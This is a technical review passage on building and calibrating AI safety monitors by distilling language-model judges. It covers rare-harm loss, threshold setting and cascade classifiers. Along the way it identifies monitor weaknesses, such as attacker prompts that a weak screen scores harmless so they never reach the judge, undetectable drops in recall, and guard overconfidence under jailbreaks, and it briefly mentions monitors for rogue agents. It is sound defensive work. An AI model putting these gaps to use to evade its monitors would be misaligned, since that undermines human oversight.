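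The ImageNet results also fit the idea that small models lose more. When teacher and student had the same number of layers, the student lost 0.4 points on the worst ten classes with 50 layers, 2.6 with 34 and 3.8 with 18. The teachers shrank along with the students, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the student's size.

Lukasik and colleagues trace much of the harm to the teacher. They divided the classes of skewed CIFAR-100 into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher on average gave more probability to a wrong class than to the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher. Unlike in the failures above, the distinction was already missing from the teacher's scores.

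These image teachers learned from the same skewed data as their students. A language-model judge has learned from other data, so it may recognize a harm that appears only once in the monitor's training set. But if the judge misclassifies a rare harm, its labels will teach the monitor the same mistake.

Distillation can also reduce accuracy for groups that are not classes. When Lukasik and colleagues tested income prediction, distillation raised overall accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. Severe cases are in a similar position in a monitor with yes-or-no labels, because they are a small group within the harmful class and the labels don't distinguish them from the rest.

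Distillation can affect some classes more than others even when the training data are balanced. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) reports significant shifts in up to 41% of classes when distilled students are compared with their teachers or with undistilled students. In one ImageNet test, 314 classes differed significantly between teacher and student at a temperature of 2, and 218 did at a temperature of 5. The softer labels produced by the higher temperature thus brought the student's strengths and weaknesses closer to the teacher's. Higher temperatures also tended to reduce differences in treatment between demographic groups, including on a hate speech dataset, though not at extreme temperatures of 20 or more.

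### Reweighting and margins

The most direct remedy for the low weight of severe cases is to raise it. Multiplying the loss on the 100 severe cases by 100 raises the penalty for missing them from 0.0002 to about 0.02 nats, more than 100 times the penalty for scoring every harmless exchange at 0.012 instead of 0.01.

Reweighting can't separate cases that look identical to the monitor. Giving the ten harmful exchanges among the 1,000 a weight of 99 raises the best score for all 1,000 from 0.0198 to 0.5, so the monitor can catch the ten only by flagging the other 990 as well. Its scores are also no longer probabilities and need correction before anyone treats them as such.

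Tests on photographs show that reweighting can work well when the features carry enough information. *Balancing Knowledge Distillation for Imbalance Learning with Bilevel Optimization* (Nguyen, Phan and Ta, 2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with a 100-to-1 imbalance between the most common and rarest classes. A student trained on labels alone scored 71.0%, and plain distillation lowered this to 70.1%. An earlier method that gives rare classes more weight in the distillation loss reached 77.7%, slightly above the teacher's 77.2%. Adjusting weights example by example didn't reliably help, and one method that did this scored only 68.5%.

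Nguyen and colleagues' method learns the weights. A small network takes as input how badly the teacher and student each fit an example's label, then sets one weight for the label and another for the teacher's probabilities. Training adjusts this network to reduce the student's loss on a balanced validation set. With a 50-to-1 skew, the method scored 82.5%, compared with 81.7% for the class-weighted method. But the validation set has 1,000 images, or 100 per class, while the rarest class in the 100-to-1 training set has at most 50. A developer with that many spare examples of a rare harm might do better to train on them.

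Kim changes both parts of the distillation loss, rescaling the teacher's probabilities so that each group gets the same total across a batch and giving the errors within each group equal weight. On CIFAR-100 with a 20-to-1 skew, the two changes together raised accuracy on the rarest third of classes from 36.8% with plain distillation to 49.7%, and overall accuracy from 57.4% to 62.5%.

These results probably overstate how well the remedies would work for monitoring. Kim's test sets contain equal numbers of every class, so a student that guesses rare classes more often loses little accuracy. In real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, the same shift could produce many false alarms. A skew of 100 to 1 is also much smaller than the skew for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 exchanges.

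*Oversampling* repeats each rare example many times during training. Repeating an example 99 times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of 99, so the two methods have the same limits. If there are only ten distinct rare cases, a flexible student may memorize them. Adding new cases with different wording and circumstances would address the scarcity better, provided the judge labels them correctly.

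*Margin losses* demand a clearer decision on difficult classes. Lukasik and colleagues use the loss

log[1 + Σ ρ e^(f′ − f)],

where f is the score of the correct class, f′ is the score of a wrong one, and the sum covers all the wrong classes. The number ρ can differ for each pair of classes. If ρ is 100, the correct class needs an extra lead of log 100, or 4.6, to reach the same loss as with ρ = 1. They made ρ large when the teacher was less reliable on the correct class than on the wrong one. This raised accuracy on the hardest class of skewed CIFAR-10 from 64.7% to 65.5%. On two skewed datasets with more classes, training broke down, presumably because they had to estimate the teacher's reliability from as few as a couple of examples per class.

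Their other method addresses the teacher's mistakes by giving its probabilities less weight in classes where it does badly, and none where it is usually wrong. On skewed CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.9% to 4.2%. On skewed ImageNet, accuracy on the worst 100 classes did not improve. The method needs labels more trustworthy than the teacher's, which for a safety monitor would normally mean labels from human experts.

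*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) points out that other common corrections, such as softening the teacher's probabilities or discarding its less confident labels, still aim to make the student imitate the teacher. Closer imitation isn't always better. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proves, for a linear model, that distillation exaggerates a bias already present in the training method, and suggests that departing from the teacher's probabilities can help if the departures aren't arbitrary.

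### Severity outputs, near-miss pairs and richer features

The image studies above didn't test the remaining remedies, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

A *separate severity output* accounts for how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose the teacher rates the ten harmful exchanges among the 1,000 at 100 for severity and the other 990 at zero. The student still can't distinguish the ten from the rest, so its best prediction for every exchange in the group is the average, 1. A borderline case with a 50% chance of a minor harm, rated 1, has an expected severity of 0.5. The severity output therefore ranks the group above the borderline case, although the probability score ranked the group far below it.

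Squared error on such a scale also gives severe cases more influence. Predicting 10 for a case rated 100 gives a squared error of 8,100, while predicting 0 for a case rated 1 gives an error of 1. But a case wrongly rated 100 has just as much influence, so the judge's severity ratings would need careful checking.

*Near-miss pairs* are exchanges that differ only in the detail that decides the verdict. For example, a user asks for a scan of a server in both exchanges, but the first includes the owner's permission for that server and the second includes permission for a different one. The developer can train the student to score the second higher by a margin m, using the loss max(0, m − (s₂ − s₁)), where s₁ and s₂ are the student's scores for the first and second exchanges. Because both exchanges have the same topic and vocabulary, the student can't tell them apart by signal words, which McKenzie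 and colleagues' probe sometimes relied on. A few hundred such pairs may teach a fine distinction better than a much larger number of random exchanges, where other details vary too.

The pairs are useless if the two versions have the same features. In that case only richer features can help, such as the earlier conversation, a record of the user's permissions or a summary of the tool calls. Anthropic's later classifier improved in this way when it began to take each reply together with its prompt as input. But every added feature requires more computation on all traffic, so a developer may prefer to use the richer features only for cases that a less compute-intensive monitor has flagged.

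| Cause of the loss | Remedies that address it | Remedies that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The features don't show the distinction | Richer features | Reweighting, oversampling, margins, a larger student |
| The loss gives it too little weight | Reweighting, oversampling, margins, a severity output | More random traffic |
| The student is too small | A larger student, or activations from a large model | More copies of the same examples |
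| There are too few examples | New severe cases, near-miss pairs | Reweighting, oversampling |
| The teacher gets it wrong | Expert labels, less reliance on the teacher | Closer imitation |

A developer can run experiments to narrow down why the student lost a distinction. If a much larger model trained on the same features and labels recovers the distinction, the small student lacked capacity. If reweighting recovers it on new cases at the same false-positive rate, the loss gave it too little weight. If accuracy keeps improving as the developer adds new severe examples, the original training set had too few. If none of these changes helps, the features probably don't contain the distinction.

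### What is likely to survive

Most of this evidence comes from photographs, so the claims here about safety monitors are inferences. The student should usually keep broad categories, such as whether an exchange concerns weapons or self-harm, because they are visible in the text and a training set can contain thousands of examples of each. It should also preserve the ranking of common cases, which are numerous enough to dominate the loss.

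The student is more likely to lose distinctions of severity. Yes-or-no labels leave severity out, and even with graded labels, the most severe cases are few and have little effect on training. Severity can also depend on a technical detail that a small model can't assess, such as whether a described procedure would work. A developer can recover some of these distinctions with better training targets and more examples of severe cases, as long as the text contains the evidence for them.

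Intent and context are harder to recover. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request, and the fact that separates them may be in a contract, an earlier conversation or a server log. If the exchange contains hints of that fact, the student may learn to use them from near-miss pairs. Otherwise, it can only learn how often such requests turn out to be harmful.

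## How is a monitor for rare events calibrated and its threshold set?

If 100 of a service's 10 million exchanges are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% correctly flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges, or about 10,000. Its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer has to read about 112 flagged exchanges to find one harmful one.

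If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When harm is this rare, better recall barely improves precision. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 8.3%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million. Both false-positive calculations are for a recall of 90%, but *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that a stricter threshold also misses more harmful cases. A developer who lowers the false-positive rate by raising the threshold will therefore get lower precision than calculated here.

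Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. They may be acceptable if each one triggers a second automated check, but not if each one blocks a user's reply.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up a thousandth of that range, so a monitor's performance there barely affects the average. Consider two invented monitors for the same 10 million exchanges:

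- Monitor A catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 0.1%, and everything from there on. Its AUROC is 0.999.
- Monitor B scores 90 of the harmful exchanges above every harmless one, and scores the other ten at random. Its AUROC is 0.95.

Monitor A has the higher AUROC but can't catch a single harmful exchange without about 10,000 false alarms. Monitor B catches 90 with none.

Real monitors show a milder form of this. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.916 but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, which would produce 100,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3%, which would produce 70,000 and 30,000 false alarms in the same number of exchanges. Recall at the highest false-positive rate the developer can tolerate is therefore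 more useful than AUROC for comparing monitors.

### Correcting scores for the real base rate

Training sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful cases than real traffic, so a monitor's scores overstate the probability of harm. The correction uses odds, p / (1 − p). By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm given x = prior odds × P(x | harmful) / P(x | harmless).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the exchange itself points to harm. If the base rate is π₀ in training and π₁ in use, only the prior odds change:

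new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a monitor is trained on a balanced dataset, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that an exchange is harmful. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful in use, the same score means odds of 99 to 99,999, or a probability of about 0.1%. An exchange would need a score of 0.99999 to have an even chance of being harmful.

This correction assumes that only the proportions of the classes change and the features within each class stay the same, which is often false. If the harmless training examples are everyday chat but the service has many professional security testers, a request for an exploit is weaker evidence of harm in use than in the training data. Attackers who rephrase their requests change the harmful class, and synthetic examples may differ from real ones in both classes. The base rate in use is also an estimate, and if it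 is ten times too high, small corrected probabilities will be about ten times too high.

The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change recall at a given false-positive rate, but it does change the threshold that minimizes total errors. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example that fits scores with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one class and 2 for the other. If the first class is harmless, the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is 1.65 however common each class is. The threshold that minimizes total errors is 1 when the classes are equally common. It falls to 0.65 when harmful cases are twice as common as harmless ones, and the monitor then flags 25.7% of harmless cases. When one case in 100,000 is harmful, it rises to 6.76 and the monitor would catch about one harmful case in a million, so minimizing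 total errors is a poor goal for rare harms.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and average error

A monitor's scores may also be too extreme at any base rate. A developer can correct this with a small set of labelled exchanges that the monitor wasn't trained on. If s is the monitor's log-odds and σ the logistic function, the two standard corrections are

temperature scaling: p = σ(s / T)

Platt scaling: p = σ(as + b).

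The developer chooses T, or a and b, to minimize cross-entropy on the labelled set. As in distillation, a temperature above 1 moves scores toward 0.5. For example, a T of 3 changes a score of 0.99 to 0.82.

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it can't correct for a changed base rate. Platt scaling can, because the base-rate correction adds a constant to the log-odds (−11.5 in the example above), and b can include that constant. A third method, *isotonic regression*, fits a step function that never decreases. It is more flexible but needs enough harmful cases at each level of the score. None of these methods can move a harmful exchange above a harmless one that originally scored higher.

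The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts cases into bins by stated probability and computes

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |stated probability in bin i − observed frequency in bin i|,

where nᵢ is the number of cases in the bin and N the total. This weighting hides the tail. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scoring of the 10 million exchanges have a stated probability of 90%, but only 5% of them are harmful. Even this gross error adds only 0.000085 to the ECE. A monitor that gave every exchange a probability of one in 100,000 would have an ECE of zero and be useless. A tester should therefore also compare stated and observed rates among the few thousand highest scores, since those are the ones near any practical threshold.

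### How well calibrated are judges and guard models?

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four dedicated guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so a score of 0.99 should have been about 0.85 for the least overconfident model and 0.62 for the most overconfident.

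The averages concealed opposite faults. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items, and its ECE was 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but had the lowest overall ECE of the general-purpose models among those Hu ranked. Its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, so in real traffic, where nearly everything is harmless, its average error would look even better. (Splitting ECE by class partly measures which way a model errs, since even perfectly calibrated scores don't match the outcomes within one class.)

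The guards were better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.13 on datasets that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

A judge's scores can also depend on the format of the question. Hu tested four models on three datasets and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the swap changed the model from mainly over-flagging to mainly under-flagging, or the reverse. A developer who uses such scores as soft labels could reduce this effect by averaging the scores from both versions of the question.

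Judges are also overconfident in tasks other than safety. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) had 14 models choose the better of two answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time. Its ECE was 39 percentage points when it stated its confidence, 45 when confidence came from its token probabilities, and 47 when confidence was the share of ten runs that agreed. Soft labels made by running a judge several times and counting its verdicts can therefore be overconfident.

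*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2025) reports that guard models are overconfident, especially under jailbreak attacks, when a monitor's score matters most. Temperature scaling and contextual calibration both helped. Contextual calibration estimates a model's built-in bias towards one answer and removes it.

These studies don't establish how well calibrated any guard is on real traffic. A temperature fitted to a balanced test set gives probabilities calibrated for traffic in which half of all exchanges are harmful, so a developer would still have to correct them for the actual base rate.

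### Does the student inherit the judge's overconfidence?

A student trained on soft labels learns the teacher's average score across exchanges that look alike to it, so errors from overconfident scores can cancel out, as they did for the ten identical transcripts. They are less likely to cancel when harm is rare. Suppose 100,000 exchanges look alike to the student and one is harmful. The teacher gives 0.99 to everything it flags and 0.01 to everything else, and it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless exchanges. Its average score is about 0.02, roughly 2,000 times the true rate of 0.00001. Half the excess comes from the false alarms and half from the 0.01 scores on exchanges it doesn't flag.

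Experiments on other tasks show that calibration sometimes transfers:

- *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) distilled image classifiers using mixup, which trains on blends of two examples. A student of a well-calibrated teacher was also well calibrated. A student of an overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher, which the paper attributes to mixup.
- *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared students' confidence with their teachers' probabilities. Students trained only on the teacher's top choice were overconfident when the teacher was small. A yes-or-no verdict from a judge is a similar kind of target.
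- *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that the usual distillation objective transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. A student can rank cases as its teacher does and still state the wrong probabilities.

Calibrating the judge first may also make the monitor more accurate. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared 17 teachers and found a strong correlation between a teacher's calibration error and its student's accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested for agents.

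Before relying on the student's probabilities in any of these cases, a developer has to check them against labels that people have confirmed. Checking them against the judge's verdicts would only calibrate the student to the judge.

### How many labelled cases does a test need?

If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance that n independent harmless exchanges produce no alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that f is at most 0.01%, a tester needs this chance to be no more than 5% at f = 0.0001:

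n = log 0.05 / log 0.9999 = 29,956.

If a monitor raises no alarms in n harmless cases, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is approximately 3/n, so the test takes about 30,000 such cases without an alarm. One alarm raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and five raise it to about 105,000. Confirming a rate of nine in a million would take at least 333,000 cases. Hu's benchmark has roughly 700 harmless items, so it couldn't confirm a rate below about 0.4%, even for a monitor that flagged none of them.

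Harmless cases are easy to find. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of 30,000 contains 0.3 harmful exchanges on average, so reviewers only need to read the few that the monitor flags.

Harmful cases are scarce, so estimates of a monitor's recall are often imprecise. A monitor that misses 5.8% of harmful cases would still catch 50 of 50 about 5% of the time (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). If a monitor catches 45 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 78% to 97%. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 harmful cases with no misses. These calculations treat the cases as independent, so 300 paraphrases of ten attacks provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks.

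### Estimating recall from few expensive labels

Random sampling is a poor way to estimate recall when harm is rare. In the example with 10 million exchanges, the monitor passed about 9.99 million, of which ten were harmful. A reviewer would have to read nearly a million of the passed exchanges, on average, to find one harmful one.

*Importance sampling* labels more of the exchanges that are likely to be harmful, then corrects for the uneven sampling. If exchange i has probability qᵢ of being labelled, each harmful exchange the evaluator finds counts as 1/qᵢ harmful exchanges. The estimate is right on average as long as every exchange has some chance of being labelled. For a fixed number of labels, it is most precise when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of the probability of harm, so an exchange that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be sampled ten times as often.

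In this illustration, the tester samples three groups at different rates:

| Group | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful found | Each counts as | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,090 | 1,009 | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| Highest scores below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Everything else | 9,979,910 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,980 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 90 / 98, or 92%, from 4,509 labels. A uniform random sample of all traffic with the same number of labels would have less than a 5% chance of including even one harmful exchange.

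The last group is the weak point, because finding no harm in 1,000 exchanges only bounds the rate of harm at 0.3%, and the group could still contain almost 30,000 harmful exchanges. A single harmful exchange in the sample would have lowered the estimated recall from 92% to 0.9%. Importance sampling measures near misses well but can't rule out a kind of harm that the monitor scores very low. Choosing samples with a second, different monitor or with user reports would cover some of this gap. People also need to confirm each harmful label in the last group, because a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly label about ten in 1,000 exchanges as harmful.

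### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed harmful exchange costs M. Flagging an exchange with a probability of harm p is worthwhile when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If a false alarm costs $5 in review time and a miss costs $50,000, the threshold is 0.01%. An exchange with a balanced score of 0.99 has a corrected probability of about 0.1%, so the monitor should flag it. The equivalent cutoff for balanced scores is about 0.91. A developer who applied the 0.01% threshold to uncorrected scores would flag far too many exchanges.

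Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimizing a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. Their validation data had no harmless security questions, so the threshold depended only on the first two weights. Because the weights apply to rates, the relative harm they imply for a single miss or false alarm depends on how common attacks are. At a base rate of one in 100,000, they imply that a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio as in the dollar example, even though the weight on false positives is ten times the weight on misses.

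Hu compares whole models with a similar formula,

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + πλ × miss rate,

where λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B comes out best when at most 5% of content is harmful. But the comparison omits the option of flagging nothing. With 5% harmful content and equal costs, OLMo's cost is 0.12, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would cost 0.05. A cost comparison for rare harms should include that option, because an inaccurate monitor can be worse than none.

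### Limiting the false-positive rate

The harm caused by a miss is often hard to estimate. *Neyman-Pearson classification* fixes a maximum false-positive rate α and minimizes the miss rate within that limit, so it doesn't need this estimate. The best possible rule flags exchanges whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff. In practice, the developer uses the monitor's score in place of the true ratio and sets the cutoff with held-out harmless exchanges.

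Choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most a share α of the held-out cases often fails to keep the true false-positive rate within α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this method on 1,000 simulated datasets with a limit of 5%. The true rate exceeded the limit about half the time, because the rate measured on held-out cases is as likely to be below the true rate as above it.

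Their remedy adds a safety margin. Sort the scores of n held-out harmless exchanges from lowest to highest, and use the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank for which

Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j = k to n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The true rate then exceeds α with probability at most δ. For α = 0.01% and δ = 5%, the smallest workable n is again 29,956, and the threshold is the highest harmless score in the sample. With 100,000 harmless cases, four can score above the threshold, though a true rate of 0.01% would produce ten on average. More data brings the allowed rate in the sample closer to α, so the developer gives up less recall for the guarantee.

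Simpler bounds can be useless at such low rates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one such bound. If a threshold flags a share q of m safe cases, the true rate is at most q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m). With 30,000 cases and δ = 5%, the added term is 0.78%, or 78 times the 0.01% target. Reducing it to 0.01% would take 184 million cases.

### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to email filtering. They compare each new email's score s(x) with the scores sᵢ of n legitimate emails and compute

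p(x) = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

Flagging every email with p(x) ≤ α limits the false-positive rate to α if the new legitimate emails are *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. p(x) is the email's rank among legitimate emails, not the probability that the email is harmful.

The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of harmless calibration cases, so a 0.01% limit on the false-alarm rate requires 9,999 cases. This is a third of the Neyman-Pearson requirement because the conformal limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 9,999 cases, a particular developer's threshold has a 37% chance of producing a false-alarm rate above 0.01%.

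Bista and colleagues set a 1% limit on the share of legitimate emails that each of three classifiers could flag. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct scores, so temperature scaling and isotonic regression didn't change its decisions, and it flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails with or without them. The conformal threshold lowered this to 0.8%, but also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For a fine-tuned BERT model with 1,176 distinct scores, the uncorrected and conformal thresholds gave similar results.

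The 4.0% probably reflects how the other methods handled tied scores. Their validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to distinguish 4% from 1% easily, so a developer who counted the flagged emails would have moved the threshold to the next stricter score. More generally, coarse scores limit the choice of threshold. Averaging three randomized runs instead of using one raised GPT-4o's recall at the 1% limit from 28.5% to 73.2%, because it produced more distinct scores.

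*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other losses, including misses. With n harmful calibration cases, the developer chooses the highest threshold for which

(total loss on the n cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. If each miss counts as 1, 50 harmful cases and a limit of 5% allow one miss. A limit below 1/51, about 2%, is unattainable unless the monitor flags everything. The loss can also be a severity rating, so that missing a severe case uses up more of the allowance.

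Strict limits on misses can cause many false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) held the average miss rate of two image detectors to 5% with false-alarm rates between 1.2% and 3.0%. At a 1% limit, one way of scoring the images produced false alarms on 19.1% and 21.9% of harmless images. A few fires were so small or distant that the threshold had to drop almost to zero to catch them. A monitor with a few very obscure attacks in its calibration set would have the same problem.

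These methods need a score to threshold, which a judge that returns only a verdict doesn't provide. For such judges, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead searches for a prompt with which the judge passes as many harmless queries as possible while keeping the missed-attack rate below a certified limit.

When a monitor checks a reply repeatedly, the developer should set its threshold for the whole reply rather than for each check. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If each of 600 tokens had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, 5.8% of safe replies would trigger at least one. Real token scores are correlated, so the developer should calibrate on the highest score in each complete reply instead of assuming independence.

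### When the traffic changes

A threshold can flag more harmless traffic than intended when that traffic differs from the calibration set. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one collection of chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. In the related task of detecting machine-written text, *NormDetect* (2026) found that an existing detector flagged 21 of 7,521 human-written documents, 2.8 times its calibrated rate.

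According to Bista and colleagues, the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε if the distribution of harmless cases shifts by ε in total variation distance (the largest change in the probability of any event). A shift of 1% would double a limit of 1% but raise a limit of 0.01% about a hundredfold.

A developer can detect a rise in false alarms without new labels. In the example of 10 million exchanges, more than 99% of alarms are false, so the share of traffic flagged is almost exactly the false-positive rate. If that share doubles overnight, the harmless traffic has probably changed, and the developer can recalibrate on recent exchanges. The developer can't reliably detect a fall in recall this way, because a drop from 90% to 45% would remove only 45 of about 10,090 alarms, less than the ordinary random variation in the total.

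## When should the monitor pass a case back to the expensive evaluator?

In a *cascade*, a cheap monitor called the *screen* scores every exchange. An expensive evaluator, such as a language-model judge, reads only the exchanges that the screen escalates.

If c₁ is the screen's cost per exchange, c₂ the judge's, and e the share of traffic escalated, then

average cost = c₁ + e·c₂.

If the system flags an exchange only when the screen escalates it and the judge agrees, then

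recall = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the screen escalates, and r₂ is the share of those escalated harmful exchanges that the judge flags.

Suppose the screen costs 0.1% as much as the judge and escalates 5% of traffic. The cascade then costs 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% as much as running the judge on all traffic. If r₁ is 0.95 and r₂ is 0.90, the cascade's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.

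When harm is rare, nearly all escalated exchanges are harmless, so the cost depends on how often the screen flags harmless traffic. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for rogue AI agents, text-matching rules, which cost nothing to run, settled 74.2% of the agents' steps, and a judge handled the rest. The saving stayed at 74% to 75% regardless of how common rogue cases were.

The judge's recall in a separate test may differ from r₂, because the screen changes which cases the judge receives. If the judge alone would catch 90% of harmful exchanges and the screen escalates 95% of them, the cascade's recall can be from 85% to 90%. It is 85% if the judge would have caught every harmful exchange the screen missed, and 90% if the judge would have missed all of them too.

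Shared mistakes matter more for false alarms. If the screen flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the judge flags 1%, the cascade flags 0.05% when their errors are independent, but the full 1% if the screen also flags every harmless exchange that the judge wrongly flags. *Agentic Security* (2026), which reviews the use of language models in penetration testing, warns that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a judge that comes from a different provider or uses a different kind of evidence. Server logs could provide such evidence, and a developer who can't investigate them for all traffic may be able to do so for 5% of it.

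### Tuning the screen for recall

A false alarm by the screen adds one call to the judge, but a harmful exchange that the screen misses never reaches the judge. If the screen's recall, r₁, is 0.95, the cascade's recall can't exceed 0.95 even with a perfect judge. Suppose a lower threshold raises r₁ to 0.99 and doubles the share of exchanges escalated to 10%. If the judge still catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the cascade's recall rises from 0.855 to 0.891, and its cost rises from 5.1% to 10.1% of the cost of judging every exchange. The developer should therefore tune the screen for recall, as far as the budget for the judge allows.

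OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5 work this way. A fast classifier detects content about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether that content is dangerous. In tests, the classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, while the reasoning model had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. The product of the two recalls, 80%, isn't an estimate of the whole system's recall, because the classifier was tested on recognizing biology rather than danger, and the reasoning model was tested on difficult cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

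In their work on cost-effective classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues paired several screens with the same large model as judge. A moving-average probe and a single retrained layer each cut computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. The screen and judge together sometimes did slightly better than the judge alone, because the screen removed many more of the judge's false alarms than of its correct alarms. This advantage might not survive an attacker who studies the system, because a prompt that the weak screen scores as harmless with high confidence never reaches the strong judge.

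A developer could instead send the judge everything the screen doesn't flag, and flag an exchange if either of them flags it. If their errors are independent, recalls of 95% and 90% would combine to 99.5%, but the judge would read about 95% of traffic. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns against mixing the two designs, after an earlier implementation combined the cost of one with the decisions of the other. In this example, that mistake would produce a claim of 99.5% recall at 5.1% of the cost, which neither design can achieve.

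### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reports how a cascade performed on real traffic and against paid attackers. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives each system's compute relative to the oldest system's. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

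| | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The *exchange classifier* reads the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it. The prompt stays in its context, so it can recognize a reply that looks harmless on its own but not alongside the prompt. It used more compute than the older system because a fairly large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, now had to read the replies as well as the prompts.

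To reduce this compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a screen about a third the size of the main classifier. The screen escalated about 10% of traffic. By the cost equation, each exchange then uses on average 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the main classifier on it. The screen accounts for 77% of that compute, which matches the share they report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. But an updated main classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the screen contributed only a further factor of 1.8.

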